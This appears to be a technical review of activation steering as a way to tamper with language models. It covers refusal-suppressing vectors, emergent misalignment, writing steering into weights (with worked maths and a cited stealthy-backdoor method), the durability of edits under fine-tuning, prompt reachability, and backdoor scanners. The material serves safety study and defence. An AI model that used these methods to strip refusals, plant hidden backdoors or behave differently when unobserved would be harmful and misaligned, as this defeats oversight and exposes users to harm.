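The figures for bias and harmfulness need careful interpretation. A lower average sentiment means the model wrote more negatively overall, which shows bias only if some groups fared worse than others. In Llama 2, the sentiment gap between American actors and actresses did widen, from 0.04 to 0.09, but the group with the higher score also changed. Wang and Shu measured harmfulness by checking replies for stock refusal phrases, but a reply without one can still be useless. In one of their examples, a steered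 model agreed to write a program for sending spam but produced a poor one.

Both model families date from 2023, and developers have changed their safety training since, so the percentages don't describe current models. But the study showed that an attacker could use steering to undo some of a model's safety training without changing any weights.

#### Is it a trojan?

In security, a trojan is something harmful hidden inside something a person accepts willingly. Wang and Shu's attacker distributes the model in a way that fits this definition, because users of the web service don't know that the operator is steering the model.

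In research on neural networks, however, "trojan" usually means a backdoor, and a constant steering vector isn't one. Wang and Shu write that "arbitrary input prompts" can set off the attack, so no trigger separates the inputs that set it off from ordinary ones, and the model never returns to normal behaviour. This also makes the attack easier to discover than a backdoor, because a standard toxicity test of the steered Llama 2 would have revealed the rise in toxic replies.

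The vector also fails the storage condition, so "hidden steering" would be a more accurate name for the attack. If the software applied the vector only when some cue appeared, there would be a real trigger, but the link between cue and behaviour would be in the software, not the weights. For the same reason, the attack doesn't work equally well through all the channels that Wang and Shu mention. The operator of a web service can steer every reply, but a checkpoint on a sharing site doesn't carry the attack unless the attacker also persuades people to run altered software or writes the change into the weights.

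### Misbehaviour beyond the original task

A steering vector can affect much more than the behaviour it was derived from. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could cause emergent misalignment, in which the model behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Cao and colleagues tested whether a vector could do the same. They took the difference between a model's average activations before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, using the same coding prompts both times, and added it to the original model's activations. They then gave the steered model harmful requests on subjects such as disinformation, illegal goods and financial advice.

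The table shows the share of replies that a language model judged both harmful and coherent on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

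In all six models, steering produced more harmful replies than the fine-tuning the vector came from, and the same was true on a second set of harmful requests. The steered replies also contained less of the irrelevant code that often appeared in the fine-tuned models' replies. The program added the vector only while the model processed the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its reply, so the model wrote the rest of each harmful reply after steering had stopped.

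Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the harm. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice did raise the rate of harmful replies, though Cao and colleagues tested them on only one model.

The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the effect. The table gives a rate of 23% for Qwen3.5-27B, but a separate series of tests gave 12.8% at the same strength. In that series, the rate rose from 0.3% at the lowest strength to 37.4% at a moderate one, then fell to zero at the highest. Only 4 of the 313 replies at the highest strength were coherent, so the fall does not mean that the model had become safe again.

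The original finding about insecure code concerned harmful answers to open-ended questions, from models that could still refuse a directly harmful request. Cao and colleagues used directly harmful requests, so their main result is that the vector weakened refusal across many subjects. That result doesn't show whether the vector also made the models volunteer harmful ideas in ordinary conversation, and earlier studies that they cite disagree about how far such effects spread. Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors for writing vulnerable code also led to harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions, while Korznikov and colleagues found that the effects of their vectors carried over only to a limited extent. An operator who has tested a vector only on the task it was made for can't assume that it leaves the model's other behavior unchanged.

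## When steering is written into the weights

An operator can turn activation steering off at any time, but can also make some kinds of steering permanent by writing them into the weights. Anyone who loads the edited checkpoint gets the steered behaviour without special software. The edit required depends on whether the steering removes a direction from the activations or adds a fixed vector to them.

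### Removing a direction

Let *d* be any direction of length one, and let *h* be the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. The product *d*ᵀ*h*, which is the dot product of the two, measures how far *h* extends along *d*. To remove the direction, the program subtracts that part:

*h*′ = *h* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*h*)

The layer gets *h* by multiplying an earlier vector *z* by a matrix of weights, so *h* = *Wz*. Substituting this gives

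*h*′ = *Wz* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*Wz*) = (*W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*)*z*

The expression in brackets doesn't contain *z*, so it is the same for every input. Someone can calculate it once and save it in place of *W*, and the layer will then produce the steered output by itself. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* and note that the edited model takes no extra computation to run. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this weight form of steering in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

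In a two-dimensional example, *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix *W* has rows (7, −1) and (1, 7). Then *d*ᵀ*W* is (5, 5), and *dd*ᵀ*W* has rows (3, 3) and (4, 4). Subtracting *dd*ᵀ*W* from *W* leaves *W*′, with rows (4, −4) and (−3, 3).

| Input *z* | Original output *Wz* | Length along *d* | Output after removing *d* at run time | Output of the edited matrix, *W*′*z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (13, 9) | 15 | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |
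| (1, 3) | (4, 22) | 20 | (−8, 6) | (−8, 6) |

The program subtracts a different amount for each input, but one fixed matrix reproduces both results. The edit changes only what this layer adds to the stream, so other parts of the model can still add *d*.

Subtracting only a fraction of *dd*ᵀ*W* weakens the output's component along *d*, and adding a multiple of it strengthens that component. Strengthening can't create a trait that is absent, because it doesn't change an output that has no such component.

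*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) calls the run-time and stored forms of removal "mathematically identical in effect" but assigns them to different threat models. The run-time form requires control of the software while the model is running, whereas the stored form requires one change to the file.

They also differ in how easily someone can undo them. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, count reversibility among the main advantages of steering. Stored removal loses this advantage. In the example, the edited matrix no longer contains the numbers (5, 5), so a person who knows *d* but has only the edited checkpoint can't calculate the original weights and needs a clean copy. If the edit had strengthened *d* instead, someone who knew the direction and the strength could reverse it, apart from rounding errors.

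### Storing a constant offset

Ordinary steering adds the same vector, *λv*, whatever the input. Researchers appear to disagree about whether this vector can be stored in a model's weights because they define "weights" differently. Glass and colleagues write that such an offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", while *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) explains how to store one in a model, and *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats every steering vector as a change to the model's parameters.

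A matrix alone can't hold a constant offset. Multiplying it by a vector of zeros gives zeros, and doubling the input doubles the output, while the offset has to stay the same in both cases. Some layers, however, also have a bias, a stored list of numbers that the layer adds after the multiplication:

*h* = *Wz* + *b*

Replacing the bias *b* with *b* + *λv* adds the steering vector, scaled by *λ*, to the output for every input. Training sets both biases and matrices, so biases are also weights in the broad sense, and Glass's statement holds only for the matrix. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes an exception even for the matrix. If every input contains an extra entry that always equals 1, the matrix can hold the offset in the column that multiplies this entry.

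*Inference-Time Intervention* steers models towards truthful answers by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel comparisons within a layer. The shifts in each layer combine into one constant vector, which can be stored as a bias. Applied at run time, the method raised the score of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the first LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness. Later, likenneth released *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, a Llama 2 checkpoint with the steering "baked" in.

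Llama models usually have no bias to edit. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, explains that many modern designs leave biases out of their large layers because the models perform well without them. The documentation for Hugging Face's *LLaMA* software lists biases as an option that is off by default. A 7-billion-weight Llama model has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, so one offset per layer adds 131,072 numbers, about 0.002% of the model. A program that loads the file but builds the model without biases would have nowhere to put those numbers, and the steering could be lost.

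A bias also acts at every token with the same strength, so it can't reproduce steering that an operator applies only at paragraph breaks, as Vitenko did, or weakens halfway through a reply.

### What weight changes and steering have in common

Xu and colleagues put fine-tuning, LoRA and steering into one formula for the output of a layer:

output = (*W* + *m*₁Δ*W*)*z* + (*b* + *m*₂Δ*b*)

Δ*W* and Δ*b* are the changes to the matrix and the bias, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ set their strengths. Fine-tuning can change both, LoRA normally changes only the matrix, and a steering vector changes only the bias. Xu's team varied the strength of all three in two open-weight models with 7 and 9 billion weights. In each case, the model's preference for the intended concept at first rose roughly in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. The model's text was most coherent and relevant near zero strength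 and became less so as the change grew. Strong steering therefore degrades the text whether the change is made in the weights or at run time.

The smallest kind of LoRA falls between a fixed vector and a full change to the matrix. It adds a fixed direction in an amount that depends on the input, as *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out in a study of image models. Removing *d* has the same form. In the two-dimensional example, the direction is always (0.6, 0.8), and the amounts are −15 and −20.

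A few stored vectors can produce most of the improvement that full fine-tuning does. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the original weights of four models and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer on mathematics problems. On a set of school-level problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as after full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 29.3% to 79.9%, against 86.5% for full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities the model already has. Some of the gain may instead come from learning the required answer format, since answers in any other format were marked wrong and the untrained models may not have used it.

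The correspondence is only approximate for most weight changes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to a feedforward network's weights and small changes to its activations have closely related effects. But changing the network's output weights affects only what the network adds to the residual stream, while steering the stream afterwards affects everything in it. Each method can therefore produce results that the other can't, and training both together improved accuracy by up to 3.8% over either alone. The paper's steering also adapts to each activation, which makes it more flexible than a fixed vector. *First-Order Steering* (2026) translates weight changes into steering vectors and derives limits on the resulting error.

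### Edits with and without a trigger

Like a backdoor, a stored steering edit is in the weights, but it normally has no trigger, so a standard test of the affected behaviour should reveal it. Its purpose doesn't have to be harmful. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses a related weight edit to remove backdoors.

An edit that acts on every input may visibly affect only some of them. For example, removing a direction for formality might noticeably change business letters but not casual chat. Business letters are not a trigger in the usual sense, because a tester looking for a change in formality would try them.

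Conditional steering is harder to classify. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes software that checks the activations at one layer and, if they meet a condition, adds a vector at later layers. The condition is in the software, so the checkpoint contains no backdoor. *AlphaSteer* (2025), a method for making models refuse malicious requests, has no separate check. It calculates the steering vector from the activation, and the vector is much smaller for benign prompts than for malicious ones. If a developer stored such a rule in the weights and announced it, the rule would be a safeguard, much like ordinary refusal training.

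Steering written into the weights is a backdoor if it takes effect only in the presence of a trigger. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports an attack of this kind.

### Fine-tuning after a steering edit

In August 2026, Glass and colleagues reported how further training for ordinary purposes affects a steering edit stored in a model's weights. They made two separate edits to each of five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the other strengthened a direction for brevity.

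They then trained every edited model in two ways, updating all its weights. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 general question-and-answer examples, about 260 of which (0.1%) were refusals. Reinforcement learning used a different dataset and a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. Neither dataset was meant to reverse the edits, but both kinds of training encouraged refusal to some extent, while few examples directly opposed brevity.

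The first table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
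| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect during supervised fine-tuning and 2% during reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the difference may not be due to the training method.

For brevity, the researchers asked 300 questions with an instruction to answer briefly and counted the tokens in the replies.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
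|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The three Llama models still gave short replies after both kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning undid most of the effect in Qwen and all of it in SOLAR, although Qwen's replies were so short to begin with that the change was only about ten tokens.

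Glass and colleagues also trained unedited copies for comparison. After supervised fine-tuning, the unedited copies' average refusal rate was still high, at 94%, compared with 61% for the edited models. The comparison matters most for SOLAR, whose edited version returned to about its original refusal rate (62%, compared with 60% originally). The unedited copy reached 79% after the same training, so the edit may still have had some effect. Reinforcement learning shortened the unedited models' replies only to 95.9 tokens on average, so most of the edited models' brevity came from the edit. Glass and colleagues made no such comparison for brevity after supervised fine-tuning.

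The researchers attribute the loss of steering to how strongly the training data opposed it. The averages fit that explanation, but SOLAR's loss of brevity fits it less well, and nobody varied the number of opposing examples. The researchers also conclude that durability depends on the model, but the refusal edit took a different form in the Llama models than in the other two, so the comparison can't separate the model's effect from the edit's.

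#### Whether training reversed the edit

Refusals returned even though training restored almost none of the edited direction's original strength in the weight matrices. Glass and colleagues measured that strength before the edit, after it and after training. Their recovery ratio, which would be 1 if training had fully restored the strength, averaged 0.004 over 20 runs and was below 0.02 in every one. Runs in which more of the old behaviour returned did not have significantly higher ratios.

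A low recovery ratio could mean that training left the weights along the direction unchanged, or that it changed them without reversing the edit. In the two-dimensional example, *d*ᵀ*W* was (5, 5) before the edit and (0, 0) afterwards. Training that reversed 1% of the edit would bring it to (0.05, 0.05), a recovery ratio of 0.01. Training that brought it to (0.05, −0.05) would give the same ratio without moving it back towards the original at all.

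To distinguish these cases, the researchers compared the change made by training with the exact opposite of the edit. Training cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, and 0.09% on average. It still changed the weights along the edited direction by an average of 1.21% of their original strength there, compared with 0.55% for random directions. In the six runs where the researchers could compare this change directly with the original pattern, the cosine similarity averaged 0.071, so the two were almost unrelated.

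The result is less surprising given how small these changes are. Training that moves the weights by about 1% along a direction can't undo much of an edit that removed the direction entirely, even if every change helps restore it. The more informative finding is that such small changes restored much of the behaviour.

Glass and colleagues think the models learned another way to refuse, but they did not identify one. They measured only the main matrices that held the edit, so they could have missed changes elsewhere that counteracted it. They also did not steer the trained models along the old direction again to test whether refusal still depended on it.

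#### Two kinds of persistence

An edit can persist in the weights after its effect on behaviour has faded. After supervised fine-tuning, the edit meant to reduce refusals in Llama-3.2-3B was almost intact, but the model still refused 63% of harmful requests. A faded behaviour can also return, as the backdoor did after pirate training had suppressed it. Glass and colleagues did not test whether further training could revive a steering edit in the same way.

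They recommend retesting the behaviour after any further training. When the operator controls the running software, they prefer run-time steering because the operator can calculate a new vector from the newly trained model.

A steering edit is probably easier to train away by accident than a backdoor because it has no trigger. The edit affects every harmful request, so any refusal in the training data works against it, and here about 260 refusals among 262,144 examples may have been enough to restore much of the refusal behaviour. Clean data doesn't train directly against a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger.

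## Whether a prompt can do what steering does

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue that steering puts a model into internal states that almost surely no prompt can produce. They therefore reject a common inference among researchers that a successful steering attack is a sign of brittle safety training. If that inference were right, the attack would matter even to a company whose customers can only send text.

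### Why a steered state matches no prompt

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on the length of its input, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Even without the limit, the prompts would be countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. With fixed weights, each prompt produces one particular vector at each layer and token position. The prompts therefore produce only separate points in a continuous space of possible activations, and Mishra and colleagues call the rest of that space holes. The function from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in the space.

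A toy model has only four possible prompts, which produce the internal states −2, −1, 1 and 2. Someone steers it from −1 by an amount drawn at random from a continuous range. The result is a natural state, meaning one that a prompt produces, only if the amount is exactly −1, 0, 2 or 3. All four amounts are possible, but the chance of drawing any of them is zero, because single points take up no share of a continuous range, just as a line takes up no area on a page. Mathematicians would say that the result is "almost surely" not a natural state.

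Real steering vectors are usually computed from the model's own activations, as a difference of means, rather than chosen at random. Adding one could therefore, in principle, produce a state that some prompt also produces. In the toy model, the positive states average 1.5 and the negative ones −1.5, so the vector is 3. Adding it to −1 gives 2 and adding it to −2 gives 1, and prompts produce both of those states. This works only because the numbers are evenly spaced. If the largest state were 2.1 instead of 2, the vector would be 3.05 and the steered states would be 2.05 and 1.05, which no prompt produces.

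Mishra and colleagues prove that for almost all possible weights, a real model is like the uneven version. For a given pair of prompts, they treat the squared distance between the steered state of one and the natural state of the other as a function of the weights Θ:

*g*(Θ) = ‖*r*′(Θ) − *r*(Θ) − *v*(Θ)‖²

Here *r*′ is the natural state of the second prompt, *r* is the state of the first just before the program adds the vector, and *v* is the difference of means. The states match where *g* is zero. This function is real-analytic, which means that near any setting of the weights it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one setting of the weights where *g* isn't zero therefore rules out the first case, and Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting for each way two prompts can differ. They assume that the texts used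 to make the vector vary in length and wording, as they normally do.

The proof applies to randomly chosen weights. Extending it to trained models relies on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that ordinary gradient descent almost surely doesn't move random starting weights onto a set with no volume. The paper uses this to show that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state at their last token.

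Someone could also force a match at one token by choosing the vector to be exactly the difference between a steered state and a natural one. Mishra and colleagues prove that the states almost surely diverge at the next token if the program adds the same vector there. Their theorem concerns a single fixed vector, and an operator who picked a new vector for every token could copy the states of any prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a prompt's effect as a change to the activations that varies from token to token, and looks for simpler kinds of steering that imitate it.

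### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small open-weight chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

They first tried to work backwards from activations to a prompt, using an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 2 million trials, whereas trying every possible prompt would take 10¹⁰⁰.

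The algorithm recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, with distances close to zero for the correct tokens. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt, because even the nearest token's activation was far from the steered one. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, even with strong steering, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering.

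The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so trying every token in the vocabulary there rules out any prompt that matches the steered activations from the start. It doesn't rule out a longer prompt that reaches the same state at a later position. To test for this, the researchers put between 1 and 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before the test request. In Llama, the more examples they added, the further the activations were from the steered ones, but the model refused less often with 32 or 64 examples. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance rose only slightly, and the refusal rates followed different patterns.

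The researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which overstates how well the examples worked. One sample reply was about a different, harmless subject. Still, the Llama result suggests that a prompt can weaken refusal while moving the activations further from the steered ones.

In an even simpler test, the researchers put a steered reply into the prompt and told Llama to copy it. The model reproduced the reply word for word, but its activations at those positions still didn't match the steered ones. This shows that the same output can come from different internal states, though an attacker gains nothing from having a model repeat text they already have.

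### The same behaviour from a different state

Suppose the toy model's output is the sign of its state, so that −2 and −1 give "negative" while 1 and 2 give "positive". If steering adds 1.5, half the difference-of-means vector, to the state −1, the result is 0.5. No prompt produces the state 0.5, so the theorem's conclusion holds. But the model outputs "positive", which a user can also get by sending the prompt whose state is 1.

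Mishra and colleagues mostly limit their claim to internal states, but in one place they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorem doesn't support that stronger claim, and their copying test contradicts it if behaviour means the text of the reply.

However, the toy model makes the opposite conclusion look too easy. Taking the sign discards everything about the state except one bit, so steering could never produce an output that no prompt could. If the output were the state itself, no prompt could produce 0.5. A language model falls somewhere between these two cases. Its final probabilities preserve many internal differences, but choosing the next token discards most of them.

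Two studies of the shape of activation space suggest different answers to whether a prompt can do what steering does. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in separate basins, regions in which later layers pull a disturbed state back towards a natural one. It proposes that steering moves a state from one basin to another, in which case the steered state would end up behaving much like the natural states already there. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), steering in a straight line led to outputs far from those the model produces naturally, while steering along the curved surface on which natural activations lie kept outputs close to natural ones. Ordinary straight-line steering may therefore produce some outputs that no prompt can.

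Zhu and Zhu proved that steering can exactly match a prompt's effect on the output of a single attention head. Changing an existing token's key and value alters both its share of the attention and what it contributes, so the altered token can have the same effect as the original token and an added prompt token combined. This requires everything else at that layer to stay fixed and the head's weights to meet a certain condition. Zhu and Zhu did not show that steering can match a prompt's effect on a whole model in this way.

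#### Text that imitates a steering vector

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tested whether text can reproduce the effect of steering. Akar ran an automated search for text that, when added to a prompt, would bring the activations as close as possible to steered ones. For a vector that steers a model to answer in German, the resulting text produced German replies to 87% to 100% of 30 English prompts across four small models. The activations moved towards the target but did not reach it, as expected from the theorem.

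German is an easy case because a user can just ask for it. Akar also tried a vector that suppresses refusal, with less success. The table gives the results for one of the models, Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Steering | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in German, 30 prompts | 90% | 87% |
| Replies without a stock refusal phrase, 22 harmful requests | 82% | 91% |
| Replies judged to comply, same 22 requests | 50% | 27% |

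The text prevented stock refusals as well as steering did, but it got real compliance on only 6 requests, compared with 11 for steering. With so few requests, the size of the gap is uncertain. In related runs, the activations were about as close to the target for refusal as for German, so closeness in activations doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The many-example prompts weakened refusal in Llama even though they moved its activations away from the steered state, so distance is an unreliable guide to behaviour in both directions.

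Searching for the text required white-box access, but using the text did not. Text that suppressed refusal in one model usually worked much less well in others, which limits its use against a model whose internals the attacker can't see.

### Rounding and the choice of weights

The theorem treats activations as numbers of unlimited precision, but real programs round them. If the toy program rounded every state to the nearest whole number, steering −1 by 1.9 would give 0.9, which rounds to 1, a natural state. With rounding, a match no longer has probability zero.

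Rounding also undermines the count at the start of the argument. At 16 bits per number, the 2,880-number residual stream of gpt-oss-120b has at most 2⁴⁶⁰⁸⁰ possible states at one position, or about 10¹³⁸⁷¹. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more prompts than that, with 10¹³⁸⁷⁵ of 2,775 tokens alone. Counting therefore can't rule out a prompt that produces a particular steered state, though there may be no such prompt, because the states that prompts produce may occupy only a small part of the space.

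In practice, exact matches seem to be rare. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons between prompts in six models and found no two that produced the same state. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no matches at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a few at 4 bits. Both studies compared natural states with one another, not with steered ones. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover quantised models, but they again found no match when they repeated their tests on a 4-bit version of Llama.

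The theorem's probabilities also range over possible weights, but a finished model has one particular set, for which a match either exists or doesn't. If the weights came from a random start and ordinary training, the theorem is a good reason to expect no match. But von Strauss notes that the proof that training preserves this property doesn't cover common practices such as low-precision updates. Someone who edits weights by hand can also create exceptions. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues point out that if two tokens have identical embeddings, any two prompts that differ only in those tokens produce the same states.

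The theorem does not apply to steering that someone has written into the weights. The edited checkpoint produces the steered states in its ordinary forward pass, so anyone who can send it text can reach them.

The theorem also doesn't set a minimum distance between steered and natural states. A steered state that differs from a natural one by a millionth counts as unreachable, even if the difference has no effect on any later layer. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close the two can be to future work.

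### How well tampering predicts attacks by text

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box tests find more problems than black-box tests, even in models that the public can reach only through text. White-box tests can therefore be useful even when no prompt exactly reproduces the activations they create. Tests that only vary the input may miss a failure that depends on unusual text, just as they may miss a backdoor. Some failures are easier to find by changing activations, because a single direction may represent a concept that many different texts could express. White-box methods can also produce attacks that need only text. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open-weight models.

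Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how closely the two kinds of test agree. They used eight methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology, producing 65 models, including saved copies from different points in training. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the input and six on the model, and scored the results on a multiple-choice test. The table shows four of the eight suppression methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%.

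| Suppression method | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

When tested only with inputs, the model with representation rerouting seemed to have almost none of the knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back. The method therefore gives an open-weight model little protection. For a model reachable only by text, the result shows that suppressed knowledge can return, but even the best prompt may fall far short of the 66% that tampering reached. The last method held up best, though it left the model barely fluent.

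In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best input attack. In 60, it did at least as well as a separate input attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate, at least as high as the damage from the input attacks the team tried. A cautious estimate can still be inaccurate, as the first row of the table shows.

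Che and colleagues estimated each model's worst result under input attacks from its results under other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between estimated and actual results was 0.77 when they used only input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering, a modest improvement. The improvement might be larger for a truly new attack, because the input attacks in the study were similar and so predicted one another well. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of average performance under input attacks.

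The evidence is weaker for changes to activations, the kind of tampering closest to steering. Their success correlated with that of the five ordinary input attacks, but only two mild changes to the weights, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text, clearly correlated with the Institute's attack. In a smaller experiment on refusal, with nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and the ordinary input attacks, though tampering did correlate with a proprietary multi-turn attack. All the models derived from the same Llama model, and the results transferred poorly to a different biology test.

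### Judging a model that only receives text

Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text-based attack on seven models, again counting a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases. On six of them, the text attack succeeded on 77% to nearly 100% of harmful requests, and steering on 98% to 100%. On the seventh, a Llama model that its developers had trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, the text attack never worked, while steering worked 91% of the time. Other text attacks might work on this model, but a company would have no evidence for using 91% as its estimate of the risk from ordinary users.

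Testers learn more about how a model will respond to prompts when it resists steering than when it fails. Prompts affect a model's output through its activations, so a model that behaved safely under every change to its activations up to a certain size would also be safe from any prompt whose effect on them stayed within that size. Testers can try only some changes, and a prompt may have a larger effect than any of them. Casper and colleagues therefore claim that resistance to steering attacks supports stronger assurances of safety, but not a guarantee. The evidence they cite that this resistance carries over to attacks through inputs comes from vision models.

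Successful steering shows that the model's weights can produce the behaviour under some internal conditions. Testers must then find out whether text can create similar conditions. Mishra and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic steered a Claude 4.5 model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated. Unsafe replies rose from close to zero in standard tests to 8% in one trial. Prompts may not be able to reproduce the exact steered state, but a real user's request could also give the model no sign of a test. Evaluators can use more realistic prompts to check whether such requests have a similar effect.

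*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an audit of models on credit-scoring and judicial tasks. Steering along a gender direction indicated substantial bias in most of the models, although the standard test of changing explicit gender words often suggested little. The auditors then put masculine or feminine names into the inputs and found the bias without steering.

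## How tampering is detected and removed

A defender who suspects tampering can test the model's outputs, examine its weights and activations, compare it with the original checkpoint, or check its training data. Few defenders can do all four, because even a company that downloads an open-weight model rarely has the training data and may have no trustworthy original for comparison.

### Outputs only

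Lazarus, the edit to fewer than ten neurons described earlier, shows how well a backdoored model can do on benchmarks. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) compared two edited versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B with the original, using test prompts that contained no trigger.

| Test | Original | Edited version A | Edited version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 30 competition mathematics problems | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
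| AIME 2026, 30 competition mathematics problems | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 88 command-line tasks | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, each edited version completed 37 tasks and the original completed 41. Each task was attempted only once, so the difference could easily be chance. A buyer who had only an edited version wouldn't know there was a difference.

ICLScan, a scanner that needs only a model's outputs, puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model copies the behaviour. Models that already have a backdoor tend to copy it more readily. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that the method works only for someone who knows what behaviour to look for. Even with the exact target behaviour in the prompt, ICLScan detected from none to two thirds of the backdoored models, depending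 on the model family.

Defenders can also monitor an agent while it works. *SilentCall* (2026) describes checks on an agent's tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other software. These checks don't require access to the model's weights or training data. They can catch a harmful command when the agent issues it, but they can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

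In February 2026, Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft released a backdoor scanner for people who have a model's files. It doesn't require retraining the model or knowing the trigger or target behaviour. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, these models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

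The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, picks out strings that keep recurring, and cuts them into candidate triggers. It then puts each candidate in front of some ordinary questions and calculates a score:

score = *γ* × attention to the candidate + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × likelihood of the usual reply

The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each part, and a low score makes a candidate suspicious. In backdoored models, attention from the question's tokens to a real trigger is weak, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, but falls to 0.08 bits if a trigger makes one token 99% likely and leaves 1% for another. The last part is low when the candidate makes the model's usual reply unlikely. Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores and flags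 the model if any of them changes its replies enough.

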